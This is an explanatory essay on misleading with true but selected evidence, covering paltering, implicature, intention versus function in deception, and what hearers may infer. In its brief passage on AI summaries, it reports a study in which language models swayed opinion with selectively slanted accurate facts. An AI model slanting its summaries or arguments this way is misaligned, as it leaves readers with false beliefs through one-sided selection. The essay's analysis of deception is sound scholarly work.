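# Misleading with True but Selected Evidence: Awareness, Inherited Bias and AI Summaries

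## What it means to mislead with true evidence

A person can lead someone to a false belief without saying anything false, by choosing which true facts to tell them. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have studied this practice under several names, including paltering, half-truth, spin and cherry-picking. The names overlap and writers use them differently, so it helps to apply them to a single case.

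*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who comes home $2,500 down from a weekend in Las Vegas. He won $2,000 at poker but lost $500 on the slot machines and $4,000 at blackjack. His wife knows he used to have a gambling problem and believes it is over. She asks him directly whether he gambled. He could answer, "I won $2000 playing Poker."

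His answer is true. He even admits to the gambling, which is all she asked about. But she will probably conclude, wrongly, that he came home with more money than he took.

The man is the *selector*, the person who chooses which evidence reaches someone else, and his wife is the *hearer*. The *pool* is everything he could have told her, in this case the three results. His *selection rule* is the pattern by which he passes on some items and not others. It might be "report wins and keep quiet about losses" or "report the best result". His wife cannot tell which, because both rules produce the same sentence this time. A selector can also follow a rule out of habit, without having put it into words.

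### Lying and misleading

To *assert* something is to put it forward as true. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), adds that a person who asserts something implicitly promises the hearer that it is true.

According to the most widely accepted definition in that entry, a person lies when he tells someone something he believes is false and intends her to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The gambler would have lied if he had told his wife that he didn't gamble. But he believes what he did tell her, so he has not lied, whatever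 he hopes she will conclude from it.

The philosopher Thomas Carson, who has written on the subject since the 1980s, argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that all reasonable definitions of lying require an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes to be false or at least does not believe to be true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other philosophers who count any statement made with intent to deceive as a lie, and on their view the gambler lied. Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, cites experimental evidence that people without philosophical training draw no sharp line between lying and what philosophers call misleading.

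*Misleading*, in the broad sense, means causing or inviting a false belief. Many philosophers reserve "deceive" for doing this on purpose and use "mislead" for accidents too, though they disagree about how much intention matters. Some also treat "mislead" as a success word, like "persuade", so if the wife does not believe that her husband came out ahead, he has only tried to mislead her. Others still call his statement misleading because it invites that belief.

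### How a true sentence conveys a false one

The gambler never said that poker was the whole story. His wife infers it, and the philosopher Paul Grice explained how in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice observed that people in conversation assume the other party is cooperating, and he spelled out this assumption as a handful of maxims. Manson puts them in plain terms in *The Ethics of Spin*, and two of them matter most for the gambler. The maxim of *quantity* is to give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. The maxim of *relation*, or relevance, is to say what bears on the matter at hand. Manson stresses that these are not moral rules, but that conversation works only if speakers follow them and hearers believe that they do.

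The wife can therefore reason that her husband knows why she is asking, and that a cooperative husband would have mentioned a large loss, since it would matter to her more than any win. He mentioned only a win, so she concludes that there was no large loss. Grice calls a conclusion of this kind, which the hearer takes the speaker to convey beyond his words, an *implicature*. In practice she would not go through these steps, and the conclusion would simply seem to be what he told her.

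Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, works through a simpler case. Someone asks whether Peter has finished his homework, and the speaker replies that he has done some exercises. The reply is true even if Peter has done all of them, since anyone who has done all has done some. But "all" would have been more informative, so the hearer concludes that the speaker could not truthfully say it because Peter has not finished. She might also conclude that the speaker does not know. An underinformative sentence thus conveys more than its literal content, and the additional content can be false.

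Implicatures also suit a dishonest speaker because he can cancel them without contradicting himself. "I won $2,000 at poker, and lost more than twice that on everything else" is consistent. So if the wife later finds the bank statement, her husband can reply that he never claimed poker was all he played. He can also excuse himself under the second half of the quantity maxim by saying he did not want to bore her with the details. Reboul points out that this makes the hearer partly responsible for the false belief, because she drew the inference.

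Selected evidence can also mislead without implicature. Suppose the man throws away everything from the blackjack table and, without saying anything, leaves the payout slip from the poker room on the kitchen table. His wife sees the slip and draws her own conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a similar example from Immanuel Kant, in which a man packs a bag so that others will think he is going on a journey. Someone reading a table of results or a list of examples may go wrong because of what she takes the author to mean, because of what the items themselves seem to support, or, often, because of both.

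### Paltering and half-truth

*Paltering* is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser did much to bring this old and rare word into academic use. *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser 2009) gives an example from Zeckhauser's life as a tournament bridge player. Asked about his successes, he might say that he recently reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship, leaving out his worse and more frequent results and the fact that one pair in ten reaches the finals. A pool contains both sorts of omitted fact. The worse results are further items of the same kind, like the gambler's losses, while the one-in-ten figure is background that a hearer needs in order to judge the item she did get.

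Schauer and Zeckhauser count more than selected evidence as paltering. In another of their examples, a furniture maker says "thank you" when complimented on a desk that he bought in a shop. They also require that the palter succeed, which the Stanford entry rejects as an illegitimate addition. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish paltering, the active use of truthful statements, from the passive omission of relevant information. If the gambler had changed the subject and let his wife go on thinking that he no longer gambles, that would have been omission. He palters by telling her about the poker, although this misleads her only because he omits the rest.

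Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) in effect defines a *half-truth* as one or more true statements that selectively stress facts favouring a certain view and ignore or play down relevant facts favouring a contrary view. Haack's *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth* distinguishes between two meanings of "partially true", which are true in part and part of the truth. "I won $2,000 at poker and broke even on the rest" is true in part, because its second clause is false. "I won $2000 playing Poker" is wholly true but only part of the truth, as are half-truths in Carson's sense.

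A person can pass on a misleading account without paltering. Suppose that the wife believes her husband and tells her sister that he won $2,000 at poker. The sister hears the same true sentence with the same omission, and is likely to form the same false belief. But the wife is not paltering, because she has no wish to mislead anyone and does not know that anything is missing.

### Omission, examples, emphasis and framing

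People who complain of one-sided evidence may be complaining about different problems, which call for different remedies. The classification of deceptive moves in *AVCORP* (2026) has separate entries for cherry-picking, withholding, strategic omission and misframing. In the gambler's case, it helps to separate omission, unrepresentative examples, emphasis and framing.

*Omission* is leaving items out. The gambler's wife asks about the weekend, hears one of three results, and assumes it is the full list. How wrong she is depends on which results are missing. If he had told her about the poker win and the blackjack loss and left out only the slot machines, she would have known that he lost money, but thought he lost $2,000 instead of $2,500.

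An *unrepresentative example* misleads in another way, because the hearer may know that she is not being told everything. If the wife asks how his gambling usually goes, he might say, "Well, last weekend, for example, I won $2,000 at poker." She knows he has played other games, but she assumes this one was fairly ordinary. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe politicians who use extreme cases in this way, and mention Willie Horton, a prisoner whose crimes while on leave from prison featured in the 1988 American presidential campaign. A single true case leads voters to a general conclusion about prisoners, though it may not be typical.

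Misleading by *emphasis* doesn't require leaving anything out. The gambler could talk for ten minutes about the poker, hand by hand, and then briefly mention that he had lost $500 on the slots and $4,000 at blackjack. His wife would have all three numbers, but she might not add them up. Newspapers also choose what to emphasize when they write a headline. LibreTexts' *Telling Only Half the Truth*, a chapter from a logic textbook, quotes the headline "Former Mental Patients Suspected in 14 Killings in County", which takes one sentence from the middle of an article and puts it at the top. For a reader who stops at the headline, this emphasis becomes omission, because they don't learn how many killings the county had in all or how many former patients live there without harming anyone.

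*Framing* is how the selector words a fact that he does include. "I gambled away $2,500" and "The weekend cost me $2,500" can report the same loss, but the second could lead the wife to think he spent the money on things like hotel bills.

Real cases usually mix framing and selection. Manson imagines a statistics office whose report shows a 1% drop in crime overall. Most kinds of crime are down by 5% or more, and murder and rape are down by 2%, but assaults are up by 2%. The government's press agent announces that "we are winning the war against crime". The opposition's press agent announces that the streets are not safe and that the government does nothing about rising violent crime. Much of the effect comes from framing, such as the talk of war and unsafe streets. An editor could remove the framing by cutting every loaded word, but the selection would remain. The government would still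 say "crime fell by 1%" and the opposition would still say "assaults rose by 2%", both of which are accurate and taken from the same report.

### When selection misleads

Selection alone cannot be the fault, because every speaker selects. Under Grice's quantity maxim, speakers should leave things out as well as put things in. The gambler played perhaps hundreds of hands, and nobody wants to hear about each one. The most helpful answer he could give his wife is probably "Yes, and I lost $2,500." That answer leaves out all three items in the pool (the poker, the slots and the blackjack), but it misleads her less than the answer that includes one of them.

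The same sentence, with the same omissions, can also be innocent. If the wife already knew about the losses and asked about the best moment of the weekend, "I won $2000 playing Poker" would be an honest reply, because she would not take the best moment for an average one. Schauer and Zeckhauser make a similar point about academic résumés that list "representative" publications. Readers know these are the author's best work and adjust for it, so they form no false impression.

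Selected evidence misleads only if the hearer takes it as complete, or as a fair sample of the pool, when it is neither. Her mistake must also affect her conclusion about what she wants to know. Suppose the man had lost $500 on the slots and won $500 at blackjack. His wife, hearing only about the poker, would be wrong about which games he played but right that he came home $2,000 up.

Her assumption is often reasonable, and sometimes the selector's role gives her a right to it. Carson gives the example of a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save a client a considerable sum but does not mention it. He holds that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. James Mahon, reviewing Carson's *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that such an expectation is enough to show that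 the adviser meant to deceive. Either way, the client wrongly believes that he has heard about every exemption worth having.

### Three kinds of selector

Philosophers call learning from what others tell us *testimony*. Reboul notes that people learn most of what they know this way, including when and where they were born. A hearer who depends on testimony rarely sees the pool of evidence, so she can seldom check what the selector left out.

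The gambler is the simplest kind of selector, a single speaker who has the whole pool in front of him and chooses from it on the spot. A teaching tradition is more complicated because teachers and textbook writers pass on examples they received from earlier teachers and textbooks, much as the wife passed on the poker win to her sister, and the person who made the original choice may be long dead. An AI system that summarises documents or argues a case also selects which facts a reader sees. How it selects depends on the text it was trained on, its further training and the instructions it receives. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment using language models, the programs behind such systems, in which falsehoods swayed opinion no more than accurate facts with a selective slant.

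## Whether the selector must know or intend the effect

Most people would say that the gambler deceived his wife, but that she deceived nobody when she repeated his true sentence to her sister. Philosophers disagree about why. Many say the difference is that he intended to cause a false belief. Others count behaviour as deception if it exists, or has stayed in use, because it misleads. On this view, a firefly can deceive, and a person can sometimes deceive without meaning to.

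### Deceiving on purpose

Many philosophers find a dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, too broad. James Mahon shows why with two examples in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In the first, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In the second, she mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells him so. Paul gets a false belief from her both times, so by the dictionary definition she has deceived him. By the same definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives him too.

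The traditional fix is to require intention. Deceiving someone then means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Steffi did not do this, so by this definition she only misled Paul. The best argument for the requirement is that without it, every honest mistake that one person passes to another would count as deception. The philosopher Vladimir Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, rejects the requirement but agrees that such mistakes are not deception, because a mistake is a failure and a person who deceives has succeeded at something.

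Some philosophers would be willing to call Steffi a deceiver. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 paper "The Intent to Deceive" defines deception without mentioning intention. On their account, a person deceives another by causing or allowing him to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or go without a true one. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) puts this account into formal logic and studies intended deception separately. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also allows for inadvertent deception, and his examples of deception include true statements that mislead.

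Everyone accepts that Steffi gave Paul a false belief without intending to, so the disagreement in cases like hers is mostly about what to call it. More is at stake when a selector repeatedly profits from a false belief without ever intending to cause it.

Some philosophers who think deception must be intentional do not require the deceiver to know the truth. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but talks Gertrude into believing that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. Michael deceives her by one of Carson's definitions, because he meant her to believe something false that he did not believe himself. A selector could be in the same position if he has read only the favourable half of a file and has no view about what the whole file supports.

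Mahon's own definition adds that the deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the victim relies. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove that there are vampires in England and Ben believes it, but not if he only gets Ben to read somebody else's book. Selectors seldom create the facts they pass on, but they do bring about the collection of facts on which the hearer relies. Ten favourable results may already have existed, but the selector put those ten together and left out the rest.

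### Deceiving without a plan

Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly down to mate. A firefly presumably has no intentions about what other fireflies believe, but biologists and philosophers readily call this deception. They therefore need a way to tell deception from error that doesn't depend on intention.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed one in 2010, using a simple game. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and what each of them gains depends on the state and the action. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set out his account before criticising it. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

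I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

where P(q) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. If the signal makes no difference, the result is zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a *Photinus* female is waiting in 10% of grass patches, but in 80% of the patches that produce the right flash. The flash then carries log₂(0.8 / 0.1) = 3 bits of information in favour of her being there. When a *Photuris* female sends the flash, it raises the probability of something false, which Skyrms calls misinformation. On his account, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and signals of that type systematically benefit senders and harm receivers.

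The conditions about gain and loss are meant to exclude mistakes. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give the alarm call when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and lets the caller get at the food. A capuchin may also give the call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator. Both calls misinform, but only the first kind of false alarm regularly benefits the caller.

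Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a formal analysis of deceptive signaling*, argue that Skyrms's analysis and two later alternatives are seriously flawed. Artiga and Paternotte report another objection, by McWhirter, about half-truths. Suppose that everyone in a population sends the same signal whenever either of two states holds. Each time, the signal raises the probability of the state that does not hold, so it carries misinformation. But it deceives nobody, because the receivers have learned how everyone uses it. Likewise, the "representative" publications on a résumé don't deceive readers who have learned how everyone uses that label.

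Artiga and Paternotte raise a different objection, that deception need not help the deceiver or hurt the victim. People tell white lies that benefit the hearer and sometimes hurt the teller. Artiga and Paternotte therefore define deception by *function* instead of gains and losses. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On this functional account, a state is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from getting a piece of information, and it succeeds.

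Natural selection gave the *Photuris* flash its function. In people, an intention can also give a signal its function. The gambler said his sentence because he wanted his wife to believe something false, so he deceives her on this account as well as on the traditional one. Alarm calls stayed in use because they often gave correct warnings, so the capuchin that makes an honest mistake does not deceive.

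The part about keeping information from someone matters for selectors because they mislead largely by what they leave out. Many birds and mammals call when they find food, but sometimes one keeps quiet. Krstić argues that accounts built on signals cannot explain deception in which the deceiver sends no signal, and he prefers the functional account for this reason.

Philosophers who define deception by intention also disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception. Chisholm and Feehan think it is, but Mahon points out that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Someone who hears selected evidence is usually both ignorant of the missing items and mistaken about the conclusion.

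Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, restate their account in terms of copying. A stick insect's colour and shape have the function of putting an observer into the mental state that a real branch would, but in this case the state is false. If the idea extends to evidence, a one-sided list copies a fair sample, since ten hand-picked cases can look exactly like ten drawn at random.

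The functional account has its own weakness because it depends on history. Animals that deceive and animals that detect deception are in an arms race, so a deceptive trait may not last long, and critics doubt that it could acquire a function in that time. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait's function depends on why it has survived in the recent past. That answer is reasonable for fireflies, but a sales pitch or a lecture can survive for several reasons at once, and often nobody has recorded them.

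### A salesman who believes his pitch

Suppose a man sells home insulation from a script that describes five real households whose heating bills fell by half. His company surveyed fifty customers, and most of the others saved almost nothing, but he has never seen the survey. He thinks the product is as good as the script suggests, and he has put it in his own house.

If deceiving requires intention, the salesman does not deceive his customers, because he wants them to believe what he believes himself. He misleads them, as Steffi misled Paul. If someone at head office chose the five households to create a false impression, that person deceives both the customers and the salesman.

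But suppose nobody planned this, and the company just tried twenty scripts over several years and kept whichever sold best. The best sellers mentioned no disappointed customers, and no one noticed that this was why they sold. The script would then have survived because it gives people too high an opinion of the insulation, much as the *Photuris* flash survived because it misleads males. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the functional account to people in this way. If the function of someone's behaviour is to mislead, it is no accident that the hearer is misled, even if the speaker never intended it.

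Similarly, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to widen their pupils because it made them look more attractive. One modern explanation is that wide pupils are a sign of sexual arousal. If this is right, the women got the result they wanted by unknowingly creating a false impression.

The script might also have beaten the others because it was short and easy to memorise. Its omissions would then be a side effect, like the thumping of the heart, and using it would not be deception. So two salesmen could recite the same five stories with equal sincerity, and only one would be deceiving people. This is strange if calling someone a deceiver is meant to criticise him, but it makes more sense if the purpose is to identify which scripts a company ought to change.

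It is also unclear which behaviour to examine, because the salesman is doing two things at once. He is delivering a script, which may have the function of misleading, and he is sincerely telling people what he believes, which does not have that function.

His sincerity may even make the problem worse. *Truthfully Misleading* describes how listeners protect themselves by judging whether a speaker is honest and competent and by checking what he says against what they already believe. A customer who looks for signs of dishonesty in this salesman will find none, and his five stories may not conflict with anything she knows.

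### Four levels of awareness

Suppose a business lecturer accurately describes ten companies that cut their prices in a recession and grew. But forty companies tried this, and the other thirty lost money. Her students conclude that cutting prices in a recession usually works.

The table shows how the verdict changes with what the selector knows and wants. The rows are ordered by awareness, and the levels have no established names.

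| The lecturer | If deception requires intention | If deception requires a function | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) chooses the ten in order to mislead | Deceives | Deceives | Yes |
| (b) knows they are one-sided, but does not aim to mislead | Misleads, or deceives if accepting a foreseen effect counts as intending it | Misleads, or deceives if the list is in use because it misleads | Usually |
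| (c) does not know, but could check | Misleads | As above | If she ought to have checked |
| (d) learned only those ten, and has no reason to suspect more | Misleads | As above | No |

The lecturer who sets out to mislead her students is a deceiver on either account, even if she does it for their good, perhaps to encourage a nervous class. She may not count as one under Skyrms's conditions, though, because she gains nothing from the false belief.

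The hardest case is the lecturer who knows that her examples are one-sided but has some other aim, such as keeping the class awake. Philosophers say that a person has an *oblique intention* to cause an effect when she foresees and accepts it but does not want it. A man who bombs a bus to kill his wife obliquely intends the deaths of the other passengers. If the lecturer foresees that her students will take the ten companies as typical and goes ahead anyway, she obliquely intends to mislead them.

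A lecturer who describes only successes may not foresee that she will mislead her students. She may assume they know lecturers like success stories, or she may plan to cover the failures next week. She has then misjudged her audience, and is to blame only if she should have known better. If she does foresee the effect, the blame is easy to assign, since she has the missing information and could supply it in one sentence.

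The lecturer who could have checked got her ten companies from a textbook, although she has access to a database that lists all forty. If deceiving requires intention, carelessness alone does not make her a deceiver.

The last lecturer heard about the ten companies from her own teacher and has no reason to think there were others. Krstić uses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin to distinguish mistakes from accidents. If I shoot your donkey because I think it is mine, I have made a mistake. If I aim at my own donkey but it moves and I hit yours, that is an accident. The lecturer has made a mistake. She meant to teach her students about ordinary companies but taught them about exceptional ones.

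The functional verdict is the same in every row of the table from the second down, because it depends on the history of the list and not on the lecturer's state of mind. If teachers have handed the list down because it wins students over to a false conclusion, even the last lecturer deceives her class, though perhaps nobody alive intends it. Philosophers who write about indoctrination have a related disagreement about teachers who sincerely believe what they teach.

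### When a selector ought to have looked

Chisholm and Feehan's account of lying covers negligence, since they assume that a liar knows, or at least ought to know, that he is violating the hearer's right to expect sincerity. Their condition concerns knowing that one is doing wrong, but a similar one would suit a selector who knows, or ought to know, that his evidence is one-sided. The definitions of deception above don't help determine when he ought to know this.

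How much someone should check depends partly on how he presents the evidence. Someone who says "one company that comes to mind" has less to check than someone who presents ten companies to show how price cuts turn out. It also depends on his role. Students rely on a lecturer because she is supposed to know her field, but we don't expect the gambler's wife to ask for a bank statement before she talks to her sister.

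Sometimes the evidence should make a selector suspicious. Even if price cuts worked four times out of five, ten companies picked at random would all succeed only about one time in nine. If all ten companies on the lecturer's list succeeded, someone probably chose them for that reason before the list reached her. That gives her a reason to open the database, particularly if this takes five minutes and her students are about to run companies, although it doesn't by itself show that the conclusion is false.

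Some selectors avoid looking because they would rather not know. Suppose the insulation salesman hears that head office keeps a folder of complaints, and decides not to read it because he sells better when he believes in the product. If he suspects what is in the folder, he may no longer really believe his pitch. He is then in Michael's position with the bridge, and deceives his customers by Carson's definition. If he still believes his pitch, that definition does not apply, but he seems hardly less to blame, since he chose to stay ignorant when he knew enough to look.

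The salesman might also read the complaints and explain them away. Krstić discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a student named Sid loves a classmate, Roz. She refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, but he decides that she is playing hard to get. Mele calls this self-deception. Krstić says that Sid has only made a mistake, because he takes a false belief for a true one, and that self-deception requires behaviour whose function is to mislead. If the salesman decides that every unhappy customer must have fitted the insulation badly, he is reasoning like Sid. Whether or not this counts as self-deception, he has read the complaints, so he cannot plead that nobody told him. A later section covers experiments on how people persuade themselves in this way.

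A selector who knows what is missing may have a duty to volunteer it, but the duty cannot be unlimited. Chisholm and Feehan's idea of deceiving by omission covers someone who knows that a company forced out its chief executive for mismanaging funds, but lets a friend believe a news story that the executive resigned for health reasons. It also covers parents who do not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus, and few people would condemn both omissions.

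*Lies by Omission*, a forum post its author has marked as under revision, describes an intermediate case. Bob does not want his wife Alice to know his bank credentials. He could tell her, falsely, that the bank identifies him by his fingerprint. Or she might see him unlock his phone with a fingerprint and assume his bank works the same way, and he might not correct her. The author grants that only the first is a lie but thinks Bob disregards Alice's wishes equally in both. One commenter replies that a general duty to share would make honesty impossible, because no one can share everything that might be relevant to someone else.

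The reply works against a duty to tell everyone everything, but it is a much weaker defence of someone who has already chosen to present evidence. The lecturer need only say that thirty other companies lost money or, if she doesn't know the number, that she picked these ten because they did well. She also has a stronger reason to speak up than Bob has when Alice jumps to a conclusion by herself, since the lecturer's own list gave the students their false belief.

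Confidentiality also limits the duty. A surgeon may be unable to discuss the patients whose operations went badly, but she does not have to present the successful ones as typical.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

Philosophers disagree about whether a selector who intends to mislead acts any better by sticking to true statements than by lying. In *The Deceiving Game*, Cohen and Zultan describe the main positions. The classical view, as they call it, is that lying is worse than other ways of deceiving. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held it, and its recent defenders include Jonathan Adler (1997) and Sam Berstler (2019). Jennifer Saul (2012) holds instead that how one deceives makes no moral difference. Clea Rees (2014) thinks that deliberately misleading someone with a true statement is worse than lying.

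Defenders of the classical view argue that a hearer has a right to the truth only about what the speaker actually asserts, that lying to someone's face is more disrespectful, and that a liar loses more credibility. A character in *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints*, a philosophical dialogue, adds that a liar makes his victim believe something false, while in other deceptions "It's up to them to make the error." The opposing view is that only intentions and consequences matter, so a lie and a misleading truth are equally wrong if they have the same aim and produce the same false belief. Adler, who wrote "If you are going to mislead, just go ahead and lie," also saw the attraction of this view.

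Cohen and Zultan tested some of the assumptions behind the classical view with a game. A computer picks one of two urns. The blue urn holds three blue balls and two orange, and the orange urn holds the reverse. An investor makes money only if the computer picked the blue urn. A consultant, whose pay equals the amount the investor puts in, sees three balls from the chosen urn, always including at least one of each colour. If two of the three are orange, the chance that the urn is blue is only one in three, but the consultant still gains by making the investor believe the chance is higher.

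Some consultants could do this only by lying, with the message "I saw two blue balls". Others could send "I saw blue", which is always true but suggests that most of the balls were blue. A third group could place a small bet on the blue urn where the investor would see it. "I saw blue" is a small example of selected evidence, since it reports only one of the three balls.

Cohen and Zultan reasoned that if lying is worse than misleading, consultants should be more reluctant to do it, and investors should trust plain assertions more. In their first experiment, with economics students in Israel, a larger share of consultants deceived when they had to lie to do so, though the differences were not statistically significant. Investors responded to all three kinds of message about equally. Cohen and Zultan conclude that the results count against the classical view and lend some support to the idea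 that the method of deception makes no moral difference.

They argue that the classical view depends partly on claims about how people communicate, and that these claims look doubtful. They do not claim that the students' behaviour settles what is right. The game is also limited in what it can show about selected evidence, because the students played the consultant before they played the investor and so would have known that every consultant sees at least one blue ball. The literal statement "I saw blue" therefore gave them no information, and they could rely only on what it suggested. People who hear selected evidence outside a laboratory rarely know the pool of evidence this well.

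This ignorance of the pool weakens the argument that the hearer is responsible for the error. When someone says that Peter has done some of his homework, a careful listener can ask whether he has done all of it, but the lecturer's students would have to ask about companies they have never heard of. They could ask how she chose the ten, but if they don't, their mistake is generalising from ten true cases, which is how people ordinarily learn from examples. Someone who agrees with Rees could add that such a selector misleads the hearer through her own good reasoning.

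The argument about the hearer's right to the truth is stronger. Everything the lecturer asserts is true, so if students have a right only to true assertions, she has respected it. But people who present a body of evidence often state the conclusion too. If she tells the class that price cuts usually work and doesn't believe it, she is lying, and the ten true examples help conceal the lie.

The point about credibility may even count against the selector. People stop trusting a liar when they find him out, and fear of this keeps others honest. But a selector who is caught can still point to ten accurate statements and say that he ran out of time, so he may keep his reputation and do it again.

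The dispute is only about people who mean to deceive, so it does not apply to the lecturer who learned just ten examples. She should be compared with someone who honestly says something false, such as a colleague whose textbook misprinted the figure and who therefore tells his students that all forty companies grew. Neither has done anything wrong, but his error is easier to correct. A student who finds the true figure will see at once that it contradicts what he said. If one of her students reads about a company that cut its prices and lost money, though, he can treat it as an exception, because she never said there were none.

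## What a hearer may believe when evidence has been selected

The business lecturer's students have good reason to trust her, so most philosophers would say they know that all ten of her success stories are true. But the conclusion they draw, that cutting prices in a recession usually works, is false.

The ten beliefs are sound, but the students then mistakenly assume something the lecturer never said, that these ten companies are typical of the ones that tried.

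The students' inference would be just as bad if it had led them to the truth. Suppose thirty of the forty companies had grown, instead of ten. A lecturer who likes success stories could have described the same ten, and her students would have been right by luck. To judge how strongly the examples support a conclusion, they need to know what she would have told them if the facts had been different.

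### Using all of one's evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *requirement of total evidence*, stated in 1950, helps to explain the mistake. Under this rule, anyone working out how probable a hypothesis is must use all the relevant evidence she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that Carnap placed it in the methodology of induction, as a rule about how people apply the logic of probability.

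*Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) gives an example of the puzzle the rule is meant to solve. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and people of that age have a certain chance of living another fifteen years. He is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and people in that range have a lower chance. Carnap's solution is to combine the two facts, which puts Jones between fifty-five and sixty, and use the figure for that range. An insurance agent who wanted to charge Jones more could truthfully mention only the older range.

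Suppes is suspicious of the requirement. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and deductive logic has no such rule. He thinks the puzzle disappears if one distinguishes the probabilities before the evidence came in from those afterwards.

His comparison with deduction helps show why omissions matter. A conclusion that follows deductively from true premises stays true whatever else one learns, so leaving something out cannot make it false. But when a conclusion is drawn from examples, ten successes may support it and thirty failures may then overturn it.

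Suppes is also right that nobody can list everything she knows, but the students don't need such a list to notice that someone chose their examples.

### The net and the game show host

In *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, Kotzen (2012) uses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington to explain why total evidence includes how the evidence was obtained. A man wants to know whether a pond holds mostly large or mostly small fish. He throws in a net that catches one fish at a time and pulls out a large fish.

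Suppose a fisherman catches one large fish in a pond where, to use invented numbers, either 80% or 20% of the fish are large. He is four times as likely to make this catch if most of the fish are large, so it is evidence that they are. Then he sees that the holes in his net are too big to hold a small fish. With this net he would have caught a large fish in either case, so he can't learn from the catch which size is more common.

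The lecturer's students are in the same position as he was before he looked at the net. People often forget to check how evidence was selected, a tendency researchers call *selection neglect*, which a later section covers.

Kotzen stipulates that every throw catches a fish. Without that assumption, a coarse net would often catch nothing in a pond with few large fish, so a catch would be some evidence that the pond has many large ones. Similarly, the lecturer's examples do show that at least ten companies have cut their prices in a recession and grown.

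One can take too much about the process into account. The man's large catch is itself a fact about how his fishing went. But if he takes that fact for granted, the catch becomes certain whatever is in the pond, and he could learn nothing from any catch, whatever net he used. Kotzen reports that philosophers disagree about how much to take into account. He also warns against dismissing evidence just because one could not have observed anything else. A man who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still some evidence that the shooters missed on purpose.

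A fishing net can give a partial sample of a pond without anyone intending it. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* adds the examples of mail surveys and preserved trading records. But a person who selects evidence can look at all the available evidence first and choose accordingly, and the Monty Hall problem shows how much this matters.

A prize is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 2 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 3.

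Suppose 300 contestants pick door 1, and the prize is behind each door in 100 of the games. If the host always opens another door with a goat behind it, he must open door 2 in the 100 games where the prize is behind door 3. He also opens it in about 50 of the games where the prize is behind door 1, since he can then open either of the others. He therefore opens door 2 in about 150 games, and switching wins in 100 of them, or about 2/3.

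Now suppose the host opens door 2 or door 3 at random. He opens door 2 in about 150 games, 50 for each of the three places the prize could be. In the 50 games where the prize is behind door 2, he reveals it. In the other 100, the contestant sees a goat, and switching wins in 50 of them, or 1/2.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, adds a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, so switching after he opens one always loses. The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door whichever host she faces, so she has to consider why the host opened that door.

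Yudkowsky makes the same point with a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how she chose what to report. If she picked those three flips before seeing the results, the chance is 8 in 9. If she reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 1 in 17. The next section explains how to calculate these chances.

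### Trusting a speaker's choice of what to say

Philosophers who write about testimony mostly ask when a hearer may believe a single statement. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* contrasts two answers. *Liberals* hold that she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it. *Conservatives* hold that she also needs independent reasons to think it is probably true, and they worry that liberals permit gullibility. The conservative position is close to the view that Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* calls reductionism and traces to David Hume. Reductionists think that what we learn from other people gets all its authority from our own memory and inductive reasoning.

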